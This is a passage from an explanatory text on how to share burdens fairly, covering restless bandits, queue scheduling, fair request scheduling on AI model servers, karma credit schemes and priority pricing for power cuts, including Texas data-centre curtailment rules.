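In the examples so far, each arm's average stays the same. In a restless bandit problem, every arm has a state that can change in each round, whether or not the allocator picks it. Sood and colleagues' main example is health outreach, where a clinic can call only a few patients each week. A patient who gets no call may relapse or recover, and a call changes the chances of each.

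Suppose regular calls would keep Ann in good health 83% of the time, compared with 40% without them. Bob would be in good health 92% of the time with calls and 83% without. Ann gains 43 percentage points and Bob only 9, so a clinic that can make one call a week and wants to maximize its patients' total time in good health will tend to neglect Bob. If the clinic instead divided its calls in proportion to these gains, Ann would get 83% of them and Bob 17%.

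For burdens, the state could be how tired a worker is or how well a household has recovered from the last power cut. A restless bandit can therefore account for recovery, which a running total cannot.

Finding the best policy is very hard because the number of combined states grows quickly with the number of people. Thirty people with two possible states each have over a billion combinations. Most methods instead use the Whittle index, which the mathematician Peter Whittle introduced in 1988. It scores each person by the highest charge at which choosing them in their present state would still be worthwhile. The allocator then picks the people with the highest scores.

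Researchers have added several kinds of guarantee to these methods. Sood and colleagues describe one by Herlihy and colleagues that keeps each person's chance of being picked between a lower and an upper limit, and others that pick everyone at least once in every fixed period. Applied to power cuts, different versions of a limit of one half would allow very different schedules:

| Limit on a district's cuts | What it still allows |
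|---|---|
| At most a 50% chance each evening | Ten cuts in a row, with a chance of about 1 in 1,000 from any given evening |
| At most half of all evenings in the long run | A run of cuts of any finite length |
| At most half of the evenings so far, checked every evening | 100 cuts in a row after 100 evenings with power |
| At most one cut in any two consecutive evenings | No two cuts in a row |

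If people need time to recover, only the last of these limits guarantees it.

*Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints* (Zamir and Hou, 2026) brings many such requirements into one model. Each person incurs a penalty that depends on their state and on whether the allocator picks them, and each has their own limit on the long-run average penalty. If the penalty is 1 for being picked, the limit caps how often the person is picked. If it is 1 for not being picked, the limit guarantees that they are picked at least a minimum share of the time. If it grows with the time since they were last picked, the limit keeps the picks regular.

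The method first finds a weight for each person's penalty that keeps that person within their limit. It then computes an index much like Whittle's that includes this weight. A tight limit on being picked raises the weight and so lowers the index. Each person's index depends only on their own situation, so the allocator doesn't have to recalculate everyone's when someone joins or leaves.

One of Zamir and Hou's simulations is close to a burden problem. A base station collects readings from battery-powered sensors, and each transmission uses energy. In a version with four types of sensor, two types could transmit up to 90% of the time and the other two only up to 10%. The ordinary Whittle index produced fresher data but exceeded the energy limits. A virtual-queue method stayed within the limits, but its data were considerably staler. The new index also stayed within the limits and came close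 to the theoretical best.

The guarantee holds only for very large groups. In another simulation, where users had minimum shares, the index left some users in small groups slightly below their minimum. A version that learns the indices from experience did nearly as well, but only after 400,000 rounds of training. A utility making one decision a night would take over a thousand years to reach that number, so it would have to train the system in simulation.

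### Exploration as a burden

Trying an uncertain option is itself a burden, because one person risks a bad result so that the allocator can make better choices for others. UCB1 puts this burden on whoever it has the least data on. If a fourth district with an average cost of 0.6 joined the scheme after 300 evenings, the algorithm would cut it off about 40 times in a row before returning to the others.

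Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, studied free riders, who learn by watching others explore, such as diners who read reviews but never try an unreviewed restaurant. The regret of someone learning alone keeps growing with the logarithm of time. A free rider who watches such a learner can keep their own total regret below a fixed amount forever. The free rider doesn't need to see the learner's results, because a successful learner soon picks the best option most of the time. If people's tastes differ, however, free riders need to know both the others' tastes and their results.

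A central allocator can create free riders even when nobody intends to free-ride. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) gives an example with two groups of people. Both groups can try an uncertain option that turns out to be worse than what they already have. Group A loses less from each trial than group B does, so an allocator that minimises total regret makes group A do all the exploring.

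Suppose each trial means a loss of 0.1 for someone in group A and 0.3 for someone in group B. Smaller differences take more trials to detect, so group A alone would need, say, 900 trials and group B only 100. If they learned separately, group A would lose 90 and group B would lose 30. If they share results, the total loss is lowest when group A does all 900 trials. Group A then still loses 90, while group B loses nothing.

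Baek and Farias propose the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains over learning alone. The product is zero if either group gains nothing, so both must benefit. In this example, group B would do 50 trials and group A 850. Their losses would be 15 and 85 respectively. The total is 10 more than the minimum, but each group would be better off than learning alone.

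They also tested the approach on records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies up to tenfold between people. They calculated the long-run regret for three racial groups, which the data label A, B and C:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
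| Nash bargaining | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

Minimising total regret put 90% of it on group C. Nash bargaining reduced this share to 68% and raised the total by only 1%. The burden was still unequal, and group A bore none of it, because the method compares each group's result with what it would have had alone. These calculations are for the very long run, so they are less informative about the early patients in a trial.

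*Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) builds on this work but aims to minimise the largest regret of any group. In the example with 900 and 100 trials, this would mean 675 trials for group A and 225 for group B, with a loss of 67.5 units each. Group B would lose more than twice as much as it would on its own, and the total loss of 135 units would exceed the 120 that the groups would lose without cooperating.

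Being picked can itself be a burden, and exploration can spread that burden unevenly. Leshchikova and colleagues used a survey of 2,499 dating-app users about their willingness to talk to another user's AI agent. Women were less willing on average. If the platform contacted the most willing 10% of men and the most willing 10% of women, women would get about 1.7 times as much unwanted contact per person as men. To equalise unwanted contact, it would have to contact women at 70% of the rate for men.

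In a simulation of 250 rounds, an algorithm that had to learn who welcomed contact nearly equalised the unwanted contact, with a final ratio of 1.03. Its regret was 2.3% higher than that of a learner that did not have to equalise unwanted contact. The unconstrained learner put too much of the burden on women in the early rounds, when its estimates were poor.

Poor estimates can make the allocation look fairer. When Leshchikova and colleagues doubled the error in women's willingness scores, women's contact rate rose from 62% to 90% of men's. But more of those contacts went to women who didn't want them, and the number of unwanted contacts per woman rose from 0.73 to 1.61 times the number per man. These results rest on what users of one platform said they would welcome, which may differ from how they would react to real messages.

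## Queues and who waits in them

A queue poses much the same problem as a power shortage, with waiting time as the burden. Whenever a clerk, a hospital bed or a computer becomes free, the allocator picks someone to serve, and everyone else waits until that person is done. (These queues are made up of people, unlike the virtual queues in the bandit algorithms, which were only counters.) If three others are waiting, choosing an 8-minute job adds 24 minutes of waiting in total, while choosing a 1-minute job adds 3. The order of service therefore affects both the total burden and who bears it.

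### Three rules for four jobs

Suppose jobs A, B, C and D reach a server in that order, within seconds of one another. They take 8, 4, 2 and 1 minutes respectively, and B and D come from customers with priority. First come, first served runs the jobs in order of arrival. Strict priority runs B and D before the others, in order of arrival within each class. Shortest job first runs them from shortest to longest, regardless of priority. The table gives each job's wait in minutes, with the wait divided by the job's length in brackets.

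| Job | Length | First come, first served | Strict priority | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 (0) | 5 (0.63) | 7 (0.88) |
| B (priority) | 4 | 8 (2) | 0 (0) | 3 (0.75) |
| C | 2 | 12 (6) | 13 (6.5) | 1 (0.5) |
| D (priority) | 1 | 14 (14) | 4 (4) | 0 (0) |
| Average wait | | 8.5 | 5.5 | 2.75 |

The server finishes after 15 minutes under all three rules. Under first come, first served, D waits 14 times its own length, mainly because a long job arrived seconds earlier. Shortest job first cuts the average wait by two thirds, and even A, which goes last, waits less than its own length. Strict priority does better than first come, first served here only because D happens to be short. If A and B had priority instead, strict priority would give the same order as first come, first served.

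### Starvation and aging

Most queues keep receiving new jobs. Suppose a server can do 60 minutes of work an hour, and each hour priority customers bring 40 minutes of work and ordinary customers bring 30. Under strict priority, the priority customers get all 40 of their minutes. The ordinary customers get the remaining 20, so their backlog grows by 10 minutes every hour and they bear the whole shortage. If priority work rises to 60 minutes an hour, ordinary jobs may never start, which computer scientists call starvation.

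The usual remedy is aging, which raises a job's priority as it waits. Suppose priority jobs start with 30 points, ordinary jobs start with none, and every job gains a point per minute. A priority job that arrives more than 30 minutes after an ordinary one can never overtake it. This limits how many jobs can go ahead of any other, so every job eventually gets its turn. But aging doesn't add capacity. If 70 minutes of work arrived each hour, waits would keep growing for both classes.

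*Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) uses a form of aging for requests to AI models. Part of a request's score is its waiting time divided by the computation it is expected to need, so a request that needs ten times as much computation gains priority ten times more slowly. When the system is overloaded, the scheduler also postpones requests that need a lot of computation and then rejects them, starting with the longest, and a rejected request no longer gains priority by waiting.

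### What happens to long jobs

Shortest job first can also starve a long job if shorter ones keep arriving. Its best-known variant, shortest remaining processing time (SRPT), always works on the job with the least processing left, and interrupts that job if a new arrival needs less. SRPT minimizes the average time from arrival to completion. The usual benchmark for its fairness is processor sharing, in which the server divides its speed equally among all jobs present.

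In the example, processor sharing finishes D, C, B and A after 4, 7, 11 and 15 minutes. Shortest job first finishes them after 1, 3, 7 and 15, so three jobs finish sooner and A finishes at the same time. When jobs arrive together, none finishes later under shortest job first than under processor sharing. By the time processor sharing finishes a job, it has also finished every shorter one, so doing the shorter ones first causes no extra delay. A long job can finish later under shortest job first only because of jobs that arrive after it.

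Bansal and Harchol-Balter (2001), in *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling*, studied how much long jobs lose when new ones keep arriving. They modelled a single server with random arrivals and focused on heavy-tailed workloads, in which a few very long jobs make up much of the work, as in real computer systems. They found that the unfairness to long jobs was "surprisingly small" under these conditions.

A rough example shows why. Suppose the server is busy 80% of the time and the longest 1% of jobs account for half of all the work. Under processor sharing, every job takes five times its own length on average. If shorter jobs go first instead, a job just below the top 1% gives way only to jobs that occupy the server 40% of the time. It may have to wait to start, but after that it gets at least 60% of the server's time and takes at most about 1.7 times its length. Even the longest jobs get the 20% of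 the time that all the others leave free, so they take close to five times their length, about the same as under processor sharing.

For this model, the "All-Can-Win" theorem in Harchol-Balter's *Scheduling* (2013) guarantees that jobs of every length do at least as well on average under SRPT as under processor sharing if the server is busy less than half the time. These results are about averages, so an individual long job can still do worse under SRPT. They also assume that the server can keep up. If it can't, the longest jobs starve under SRPT, while delays keep growing for all jobs under processor sharing.

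### A fair share of the server

Waiting times alone can't settle whether a queue is fair, because people may deserve to go first either for having arrived earlier or for needing less time. David Raz, Hanoch Levy and Benjamin Avi-Itzhak proposed a measure that takes both into account, the resource allocation queueing fairness measure. When $N(t)$ jobs are present at time $t$, each is entitled to $1/N(t)$ of the server. If job $i$ needs $s_i$ minutes of service, arrives at $a_i$ and leaves at $d_i$, its deviation is

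$$D_i = s_i - \int_{a_i}^{d_i} \frac{dt}{N(t)}.$$

A job with a negative figure got less than its fair share of service while it was in the queue. The variance of these figures measures the unfairness of the whole queue.

In the example, first come, first served puts A 6 minutes above its fair share and D 4.3 minutes below. Shortest job first puts A 2.9 minutes below and the others about 1 minute above. The variance is 15.2 for first come, first served, 11.2 for strict priority and 2.9 for shortest job first.

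The order of arrival matters more when jobs are equally long. Suppose two jobs take 4 minutes each and the second arrives 3 minutes after the first. If the server finishes the first job before starting the second, the deviations are half a minute either way. If it interrupts the first job to do the second, the deviations are 2 minutes.

People often use the variance of waiting times as a simpler measure of fairness. Raz, Avi-Itzhak and Levy, in *Locality of reference and the use of Sojourn time variance*, point out that this variance can include differences unrelated to the order of service. If customers wait 1 minute on a quiet Tuesday and 30 on a busy Friday, the variance is high, although nobody on Friday lost their place to someone on Tuesday. The measure based on shares of the server avoids this because it compares only jobs within the same busy period, an unbroken stretch in which the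 server has work.

### Work that goes to the fastest

The work of serving a queue is also a burden on the people who do it. The quickest way to clear a queue is usually to send each customer to the fastest free server. But Mandelbaum, Momčilović and Tseytlin (2012), in *On Fair Routing from Emergency Departments to Hospital Wards*, note that in large systems this leaves idle time only for the slowest servers. Fast servers get more work because they are fast, which gives them a reason to slow down.

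Many call centres give the next customer to whoever has been idle longest. Idle spells then last about as long for everyone, but someone who works twice as fast has about twice as many. If the slower of two workers is idle 5% of the time, the faster is idle about 10% of the time and still serves 1.9 times as many customers.

Mandelbaum and colleagues studied four wards in a large Israeli hospital that took similar patients from the emergency department:

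| | Ward A | Ward B | Ward C | Ward D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beds | 45 | 30 | 44 | 42 |
| Average stay (days) | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Beds occupied | 97.8% | 94.4% | 86.8% | 91.1% |
| Admissions per bed per month | 4.58 | 6.38 | 4.89 | 4.86 |
| Patients readmitted within three months | 16.4% | 17.4% | 19.2% | 17.6% |

Ward B admitted at least 30% more patients per bed than any other ward. Admissions, discharges and the first days of a stay take the most staff time, but the hospital staffed wards by number of beds, so ward B's staff had the heaviest load. Ward B's shorter stays don't seem to come from easier cases or careless discharges, since the ward took more than its share of complex patients and had an ordinary readmission rate.

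The hospital already had a rotation scheme called the Justice Table. According to the study's *Online Appendix* (2012), each ward had previously taken all new patients on its day on duty but could refuse them, and patients waited 10.5 hours on average for a transfer. The Justice Table instead assigned patients one at a time, with a separate rotation for each of three levels of care and fewer turns for smaller wards. The average wait fell to 66 minutes, but the hospital took away the wards' power to refuse patients at the same time, so the new rotation may not account for the whole drop.

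Under the Justice Table, ward B should have taken two patients for every three that ward A took. In the period that the table covers, ward B took 187.6 patients a month and ward A took 205.5. By then, staff often placed patients without using the program, and overloaded wards could ask to skip a turn, which a ward that empties its beds quickly has less reason to do.

Following the rotation strictly would have had a drawback too, because Ward B's roughly 137 patients a month, staying 4.5 days on average, would have filled only 68% of its beds. A ward's occupancy is its admissions per bed multiplied by the average stay, so wards with different average stays can't have both equal occupancy and equal admissions per bed.

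Mandelbaum and colleagues propose a compromise in which the hospital picks a ward at random, with each ward's chance proportional to its number of free beds. If ward A has three free beds and ward B has two, ward B has a 40% chance of getting the patient. They prove that under this rule a faster ward has lower occupancy than a slower one but still admits more patients per bed. In large systems, the rule divides idle time the same way longest-idle-first does, without tracking how long each bed has been empty.

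Mandelbaum and colleagues estimate that patients would be 7% more likely to have to wait for a bed than if the fastest ward always came first. That figure excludes waits for staff and equipment. Because of those waits, only 2.7% of patients reached their ward within 15 minutes, although at least one ward had a free bed about 84% of the time. Rewarding speed also has a risk, and the researchers mention call-centre agents who hung up on customers to keep their average times low.

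### Sharing an AI model's servers

Servers that run AI models work on requests from many clients at once, as far as memory allows, and usually admit requests first come, first served. A client who sends a large number of requests can therefore delay everyone else. Many providers limit how many requests each client can send per minute, but this wastes capacity when few others are using the system.

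*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a running-total rule instead. The server keeps a counter for each client, and when memory becomes free, it admits the oldest request from the waiting client with the lowest counter. It adds 1 to the counter for each input token and 2 for each output token, because output tokens take more resources to process. It adds the output tokens as the model produces them, so it doesn't need to know the length of an answer in advance. If one client's requests are ten times as long as another's, the server handles about ten of the shorter requests for each longer one.

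The difference in service between any two clients who always have requests waiting stays below a fixed limit, however long they queue. With memory for 10,000 tokens, the limit is 40,000 units. A scheduler that always fills the available memory and never interrupts a request cannot guarantee a limit below 20,000 units.

Sheng and colleagues also replayed ten minutes of real traffic from 27 sources. Compared with first come, first served, their scheduler reduced the average gap in service from 434 to 252 units, while the server processed about as many tokens per second (779 against 777). A limit of five requests per minute reduced the gap to 84 but cut the server's output to 340 tokens per second. Much of that reduction in the gap came from giving less service to the sources that had been receiving the most.

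Later schedulers address weaknesses of this approach. Requests from the same client often begin with the same text, so the server can save work by reusing earlier results, but alternating between clients makes this harder. The scheduler in *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each client an allowance of service. Among clients with allowance left, it favours requests that can reuse the most text, and it tops up the allowances once every waiting client has run out. It processed up to 2.87 times as much as the token-counting scheduler. A larger allowance permits more reuse but also larger gaps between clients. *Equinox* (2025) argues that tokens alone are a poor measure of service, and keeps one counter for the delays users experience and another for their use of the hardware.

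Equal totals can also hide long delays. *Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which one client made heavy demands while another stayed within its fair share. The second client waited about 90 seconds for the first token of an answer under the token-counting scheduler, compared with 3.2 seconds under the paper's own scheduler. The paper's scheduler gives each token a deadline, which is the time it would take if the client had a fixed share of the machine to itself, plus a set allowance. This is closer to anytime fairness than to long-term fairness, but it protects only clients who stay within their share.

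In *Justitia*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view, that users care about when a whole task finishes, not whether they get an equal share at every moment. They work out the order in which AI agents would finish under equal sharing and serve the agents one after another in that order. As with the four jobs above, this can help some without delaying others. In a test with two agents, average completion time fell from 210 to 166 seconds, and neither finished later. In a larger test, the average was 57.5% lower than under the token-counting scheduler, although 8% of agents finished later, by less than 10% on average. The method depends on predicting how much work each agent will need.

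*Cascade* (2026) reports that leading schedulers meet more of their response-time targets only by treating long requests unfairly. Short tasks can also suffer when a server keeps an agent's data in memory while the agent is busy with another tool. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that this cut the median delay from 1.4 times the level expected under equal sharing to that level itself. But the delay that only the worst-off 1% of agents exceeded rose from 6.6 to 10.7 times the equal-sharing level, because other agents could not get access.

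The proposed remedy is a form of aging based on each agent's whole task. The scheduler divides the service an agent was entitled to by the work it has completed. If five agents share a server for 100 seconds, each is entitled to 20 seconds of service, so an agent that has completed 10 seconds' worth of work scores 2. The scheduler runs agents with higher scores first, and admits any agent above a set score even if memory is over its normal limit. In the tests, this cut the worst delays by 44% on average, while the server's output ranged from 92% to 127% of the existing systems' output.

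### People who queue repeatedly

Most measures of queue fairness judge each visit separately. Suppose Ann and Bob arrive together every day, each with a 30-minute job. Whoever goes first gets 15 minutes more than a fair share of the server's time, and the other gets 15 minutes less. The variance of these deviations is the same whether they take turns or Ann always goes first. But if Ann always goes first, Bob is 1,500 minutes short of his fair share after 100 days, whereas he would have no shortfall if they took turns.

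Adding up each person's deviations across visits would reveal the problem, and letting whoever is further behind go first would fix it. If the jobs are equally long, this doesn't increase total waiting time. But if Ann's job takes 20 minutes and Bob's takes 30, serving the shorter job first makes Bob wait every day, and taking turns would raise the average total wait per day from 20 minutes to 25. As with the three districts, a small but stable difference is enough to put the whole burden on one person.

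Sheng and colleagues designed their scheduler to limit how much past usage affects a client's priority. When a client returns after a break, the server raises that client's counter to at least the lowest among the clients already waiting. Without this step, a client could save up unused service and later crowd out the others. In a test without it, a client who had made few requests for five minutes got far more than an equal share of service over the next five.

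A record of deviations would avoid this drawback because it changes only while a person is in the queue. Staying away would earn no credit, just as people in a car pool owe nothing for days they stay at home. Lee and colleagues' score works this way within a single task, but each task starts with a new score, so a user whose last task was badly delayed gets no priority for the next.

Keeping such a record also requires recognising people when they return. A supermarket checkout usually can't do this, but a clinic with patient numbers or a ride platform that queues its drivers can. If people can open several accounts, someone who is ahead could start again from zero under a new name.

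## Letting people trade turns or accept burdens for pay

A running total shows who has borne the most so far, but not who would mind least today. If Ann is late for a flight and Bob has nowhere to be, it makes sense for Ann to go first, even on a day when it is her turn to wait. But if the allocator asked people how urgent their trips were, they would soon call every trip urgent. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1980 theorem by Aanund Hylland on this problem. With three or more possible outcomes, a one-off rule that never rewards lying and never passes over an outcome that would help someone and hurt no one amounts to picking a person at random and doing what that person wants.

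When allocation decisions repeat, the allocator can require people to give way on other days in exchange for a turn today. A karma scheme does this with credits that nobody can buy or sell for money.

### How a karma scheme works

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, describe several versions. A typical one works like this:

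1. Everyone starts with the same balance, say 9 credits.
2. When two people want the same thing, such as to go first at a junction, each makes a sealed bid of no more than their balance.
3. The higher bidder goes first and pays the bid. A coin toss settles ties.
4. The scheme shares out all the payments equally among everyone, including those who paid.
5. Balances carry over to the next round.

*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three drivers, here called Ann, Bob and Carla. In each encounter between two drivers, one is in a hurry and bids 6 credits. Both then get 3 credits back, the average payment when half of all drivers pay 6.

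| Encounter | Bids | Goes first | Ann's balance afterwards | Bob's | Carla's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann 6, Bob 2 | Ann | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | Bob 6, Carla 3 | Bob | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | Carla 6, Ann 1 | Carla | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Each driver has gone first once, when in a hurry, and all three are back where they started. If a driver loses 5 units by waiting when in a hurry and 1 unit otherwise, the drivers lose 3 units in total over the three encounters. They would lose 9 on average if a coin toss decided each encounter.

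Credits can also divide drivers between two roads. Suppose the fast road flows freely only if at most a third of drivers use it. If the fast road costs 2 credits and the slow road earns 1, each driver can afford the fast road one day in three and has a reason to save it for days that matter. The 2022 paper by Elokda and colleagues cites earlier work showing that an artificial currency can produce the best overall traffic pattern on a two-road network without tolls.

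The main real example is a system in which US food banks bid credits for donated food. The credits they spend go back to all the food banks at the end of each day. According to Elokda and colleagues, the system increased participation and helped donations move more freely.

### Theory and a test with 400 people

How much to bid depends on what a credit will be worth later. Suppose giving way costs a person $u$ today and their balance is $k$. In the 2022 model, the best bid $b$ is the one that achieves the minimum in

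$$V(u,k) = \min_{b \le k} \big\{\, u \cdot \Pr(\text{lose} \mid b) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}[V(u', k')] \,\big\}.$$

Here $V$ is the person's expected cost from now on, $u'$ and $k'$ are their urgency and balance next time, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on the future. A higher bid makes losing today less likely but leaves fewer credits for a later emergency.

Elokda and colleagues prove that there is a stable pattern in which everyone bids as well as they can given how others bid, and the distribution of karma balances stays the same. It is not known whether there is only one such pattern or whether people would learn it. In simulations where people gave enough weight to the future, karma did nearly as well as an allocator that always knew whose need was most urgent, and it shared access much more evenly.

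The test with real people had more modest results. Elokda and colleagues recruited 400 people on an online marketplace for small tasks and put them in groups of 20. In each of 50 rounds, the software paired people at random, showed each their own urgency and asked for a bid. Everyone started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. The winner scored points equal to their urgency, and points determined pay. In half the groups, urgency was 1 or 5 with equal probability. In the other half, it was 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise.

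Always choosing the more urgent person would have raised scores by 33% over a coin toss in the first condition and 50% in the second, but the groups' median gains were 5% and 9%. Nineteen of the 20 groups beat the coin toss. Simulated turn-taking did no better than the coin toss because turns don't depend on urgency. The participants' main mistake was bidding too much when little was at stake. Those who could bid only nothing or half their balance did about as well as those who could bid any amount. Practice or training may matter more than the range of allowed bids, since 28 graduate students from a game theory class had a median gain of 37%, compared with 13% for online participants under the same rules.

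The lowest-scoring tenth of participants did worse than the lowest tenth would have done with coin tosses. This group included most of the 23 people who dropped out. After they left, the software bid zero for them. In a scheme for power cuts, someone who never bid would lose power nearly every time they competed with someone who did, so the scheme would need a sensible default bid for people who forget or don't understand it.

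### Hoarding, newcomers and constant need

Patient people can accumulate credits at the expense of others. When Elokda and colleagues simulated a population in which half the people cared much less about the future, the patient half built up larger balances and got the resource somewhat more often. A small tax on balances, with the proceeds shared equally, removed the gap. The tax was 0.005 times the square of the balance, so it took 5% of a 10-credit balance and 10% of a 20-credit balance. A cap on balances, as in the experiment, also limits hoarding.

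Newcomers need a starting balance, or they couldn't outbid anyone in an emergency. But then, as with records of past waits, people whose balance has run low could rejoin under a new name, unless the scheme ties each account to a vehicle or an electricity meter.

People use up credits when they exaggerate their urgency, so a karma scheme doesn't need to check whether they are telling the truth. An older method gives everyone a fixed number of "urgent" tokens for a set period, but the allocator must know how often people typically have urgent needs. In simulations where the allocator's estimate was off by a factor of about two, the method still achieved roughly half the possible gain, more than the online participants achieved with karma.

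People whose need is often high do badly under karma. In one of the 2022 simulations, most people's need was urgent 10% of the time, but for a tenth of the population it was urgent half the time. An allocator with access to everyone's urgency would have given this tenth the resource in 68% of their encounters. Under karma they got it in 44%, while the others got it in 51%. Over time, each person can spend only as much as they receive from the equal redistribution, so people whose winning bids are usually high win less often.

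That result is reasonable if someone is always in a hurry because they plan badly, but not if they depend on medical equipment. The scheme could give people with a medical need a larger share of the redistributed credits, but somebody would have to verify the need.

### Repaying people who lend early

A karma credit has no fixed value, so giving way on a quiet day may buy little on a busy one. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, define a firmer guarantee for people who each contribute part of a shared resource, such as computing power. In their example, three people each contribute 1 unit per round:

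| | Needs in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Receives without a record | Receives with credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 3 |

Without a record, C lends 2 units, never gets them back, and ends with 1 unit while the others have 4 each. With credits, all three end with 3.

Under credit fairness, a person's entitlement in each round is their own contribution plus any credits or minus any debt. Nobody may receive more than their entitlement while someone else has less than theirs and wants more. A lender earns at least one credit for every unit that others could not have had without them, and the total number of credits never grows. If the allocator also wastes nothing, nobody ends up with less than they would have had by keeping their own share. Lenders get priority but no repayment date, so two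 lenders who need their units back at the same time may both have to wait.

Zahedi and Freeman prove that under any rule that treats everyone alike, wastes nothing and is credit fair, someone can sometimes gain by lying about their needs. In their example, a person raises their total over five rounds from 4 units to 4.5 by claiming to need nothing in the first round.

They also simulated 50 people sharing computing power for 500 rounds, with needs based on Google's records. Nobody did worse under their rule than they would have alone, but about 36% did worse under a running-total rule, which favours whoever has received least, though nobody lost more than about 4%. The running-total rule kept totals more equal relative to contributions, so an allocator has to choose between equalising totals and protecting people who lend.

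### Paying for priority

Money can serve the same purpose as credits, and people can spend it on other things. In *Priority Service* (1987), the economists Hung-po Chao and Robert Wilson proposed that utilities let customers choose their place in the order of power cuts and charge more for later places. Customers choose according to how much they mind losing power, so the utility doesn't have to know how much an outage would hurt each of them or hold an auction every evening. A few classes of service are enough to capture most of the benefit.

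Suppose a region has equal numbers of three types of household, and a third of all homes must lose power for an hour on each of 300 evenings. The utility offers $180 a year to households that agree to accept the outage on all 300 evenings, and charges the others $90 each to fund the payments.

| Household type | Cost of an hour without power | Result under rotation | Result with the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
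| First | $0.50 | Loses $50 | Gains $30 |
| Second | $1 | Loses $100 | Pays $90 |
| Third | $3 | Loses $300 | Pays $90 |

Only the first type accepts the cuts, because 300 hours would cost the second type $300. Every household is better off than under rotation, although the burden is as concentrated as possible.

Interruptible contracts for factories have worked in a similar way for decades. The factory pays a lower rate all year, and in return the utility may cut its supply in a shortage, usually with notice and up to a maximum number of hours. The discount compensates customers for a risk they can misjudge. In California's power crisis of 2000 and 2001, utilities interrupted these customers far more often than many had expected, and some customers tried to leave the schemes.

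### Data centres and other large users

Cutting power to one large user can spare many small ones. If a home uses 4 kilowatts on a hot afternoon, switching off a 260-megawatt data centre frees as much power as cutting off 65,000 homes.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in June 2025, combines compulsory and paid reductions:

- Utilities must be able to cut off large users that connect to the transmission network after 2025 whenever they are cutting off other customers. Certain critical industrial and gas facilities are exempt.
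- New sites above 75 megawatts must disclose their backup generators. If these can supply at least half of a site's demand, the grid operator ERCOT can have the utility order the site to run them or use less power, once ERCOT has called on nearly all the services it pays for.
- ERCOT must set up a service that buys reductions from users of at least 75 megawatts, with at least 24 hours' notice. Users that already cut back when prices rise cannot take part, which avoids paying them for something they would have done anyway.

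The first provision makes it possible to cut off large users but doesn't require cutting them off before households. The second comes closer to requiring that order, since ERCOT can use it before ordinary customers lose power.

A rule in the Texas Register (2026) sets stricter terms for data centres that share a grid connection with an existing power plant. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, these data centres must be able to shut off completely within 30 minutes, are not paid for doing so, and may not join paid schemes. In July 2026, the state's utility commission applied these terms to a planned 260-megawatt data centre beside a wind farm. The developers objected that sudden shutdowns could damage hardware and destroy data. The commission replied that the developers had accepted this risk in exchange for a faster connection. This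 argument from consent is more convincing for a company choosing a site than it would be for a household with only one utility.

Texas is still revising its other rules for large users. In August 2026, the governor ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect. In September, the commission adopted connection standards without the non-refundable fee it had proposed in March (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

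National policy is less settled. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* describes a proposal to cut power first to new data centres of 50 megawatts or more, unless they bring their own generation. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that a federal emergency order in October 2026 allowed large users to be told to switch to backup power. Days later, *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported that federal regulators had rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden in shortages.

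### Would poor people sell their reliability?

In the priority menu, the first type of household may accept 300 dark evenings because $180 matters more to it, not because it minds the dark less. Poorer households would then have more outages. Critics make the same complaint about toll roads. Elokda and colleagues (2025) note that critics call toll lanes on US highways "Lexus lanes", and that New York's congestion charge began at $9 instead of the planned $15 after years of opposition.

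One reply is that a ban on selling doesn't make anyone less poor. The first type of household considers itself $80 better off with the menu than under rotation. But the household may include children or a sick relative who didn't agree to the sale.

What people have before they trade also matters. Under the menu, a poor household with a ventilator must find $90 to keep the power on. If the utility started from rotation and let people buy or sell turns, a household that didn't trade would lose 100 hours of power and pay nothing. Exempting homes with medical equipment would protect the ventilator user under either system.

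Equal credits that nobody can trade for money give rich and poor the same budget. With tradable credits, people who give way get paid, but Elokda and colleagues point out that wealthy people keep their advantage. But a ban on trading stops households that would rather have money from selling their credits. It also doesn't remove every advantage of wealth, because a household with a battery can give way with little inconvenience and save its credits.

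A cap on how many outage hours a household can take on keeps much of the benefit of trade. If no household could take more than 150 hours, the first two types would share the outages equally. For one household of each type, the outages would then cost $225 in total, compared with $150 without the cap and $450 under rotation.

The utility can also guarantee every home enough power for a refrigerator, a few lights and medical equipment, and let people sell only what they use above that. This requires meters that can limit a home's power rather than only switch it off, and it spreads the cuts over more homes. If each home uses 2 kilowatts and keeps a guaranteed 0.5, a 1-megawatt shortage means limiting 667 homes instead of switching off 500.

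## Power cuts that rotate and power cuts that do not

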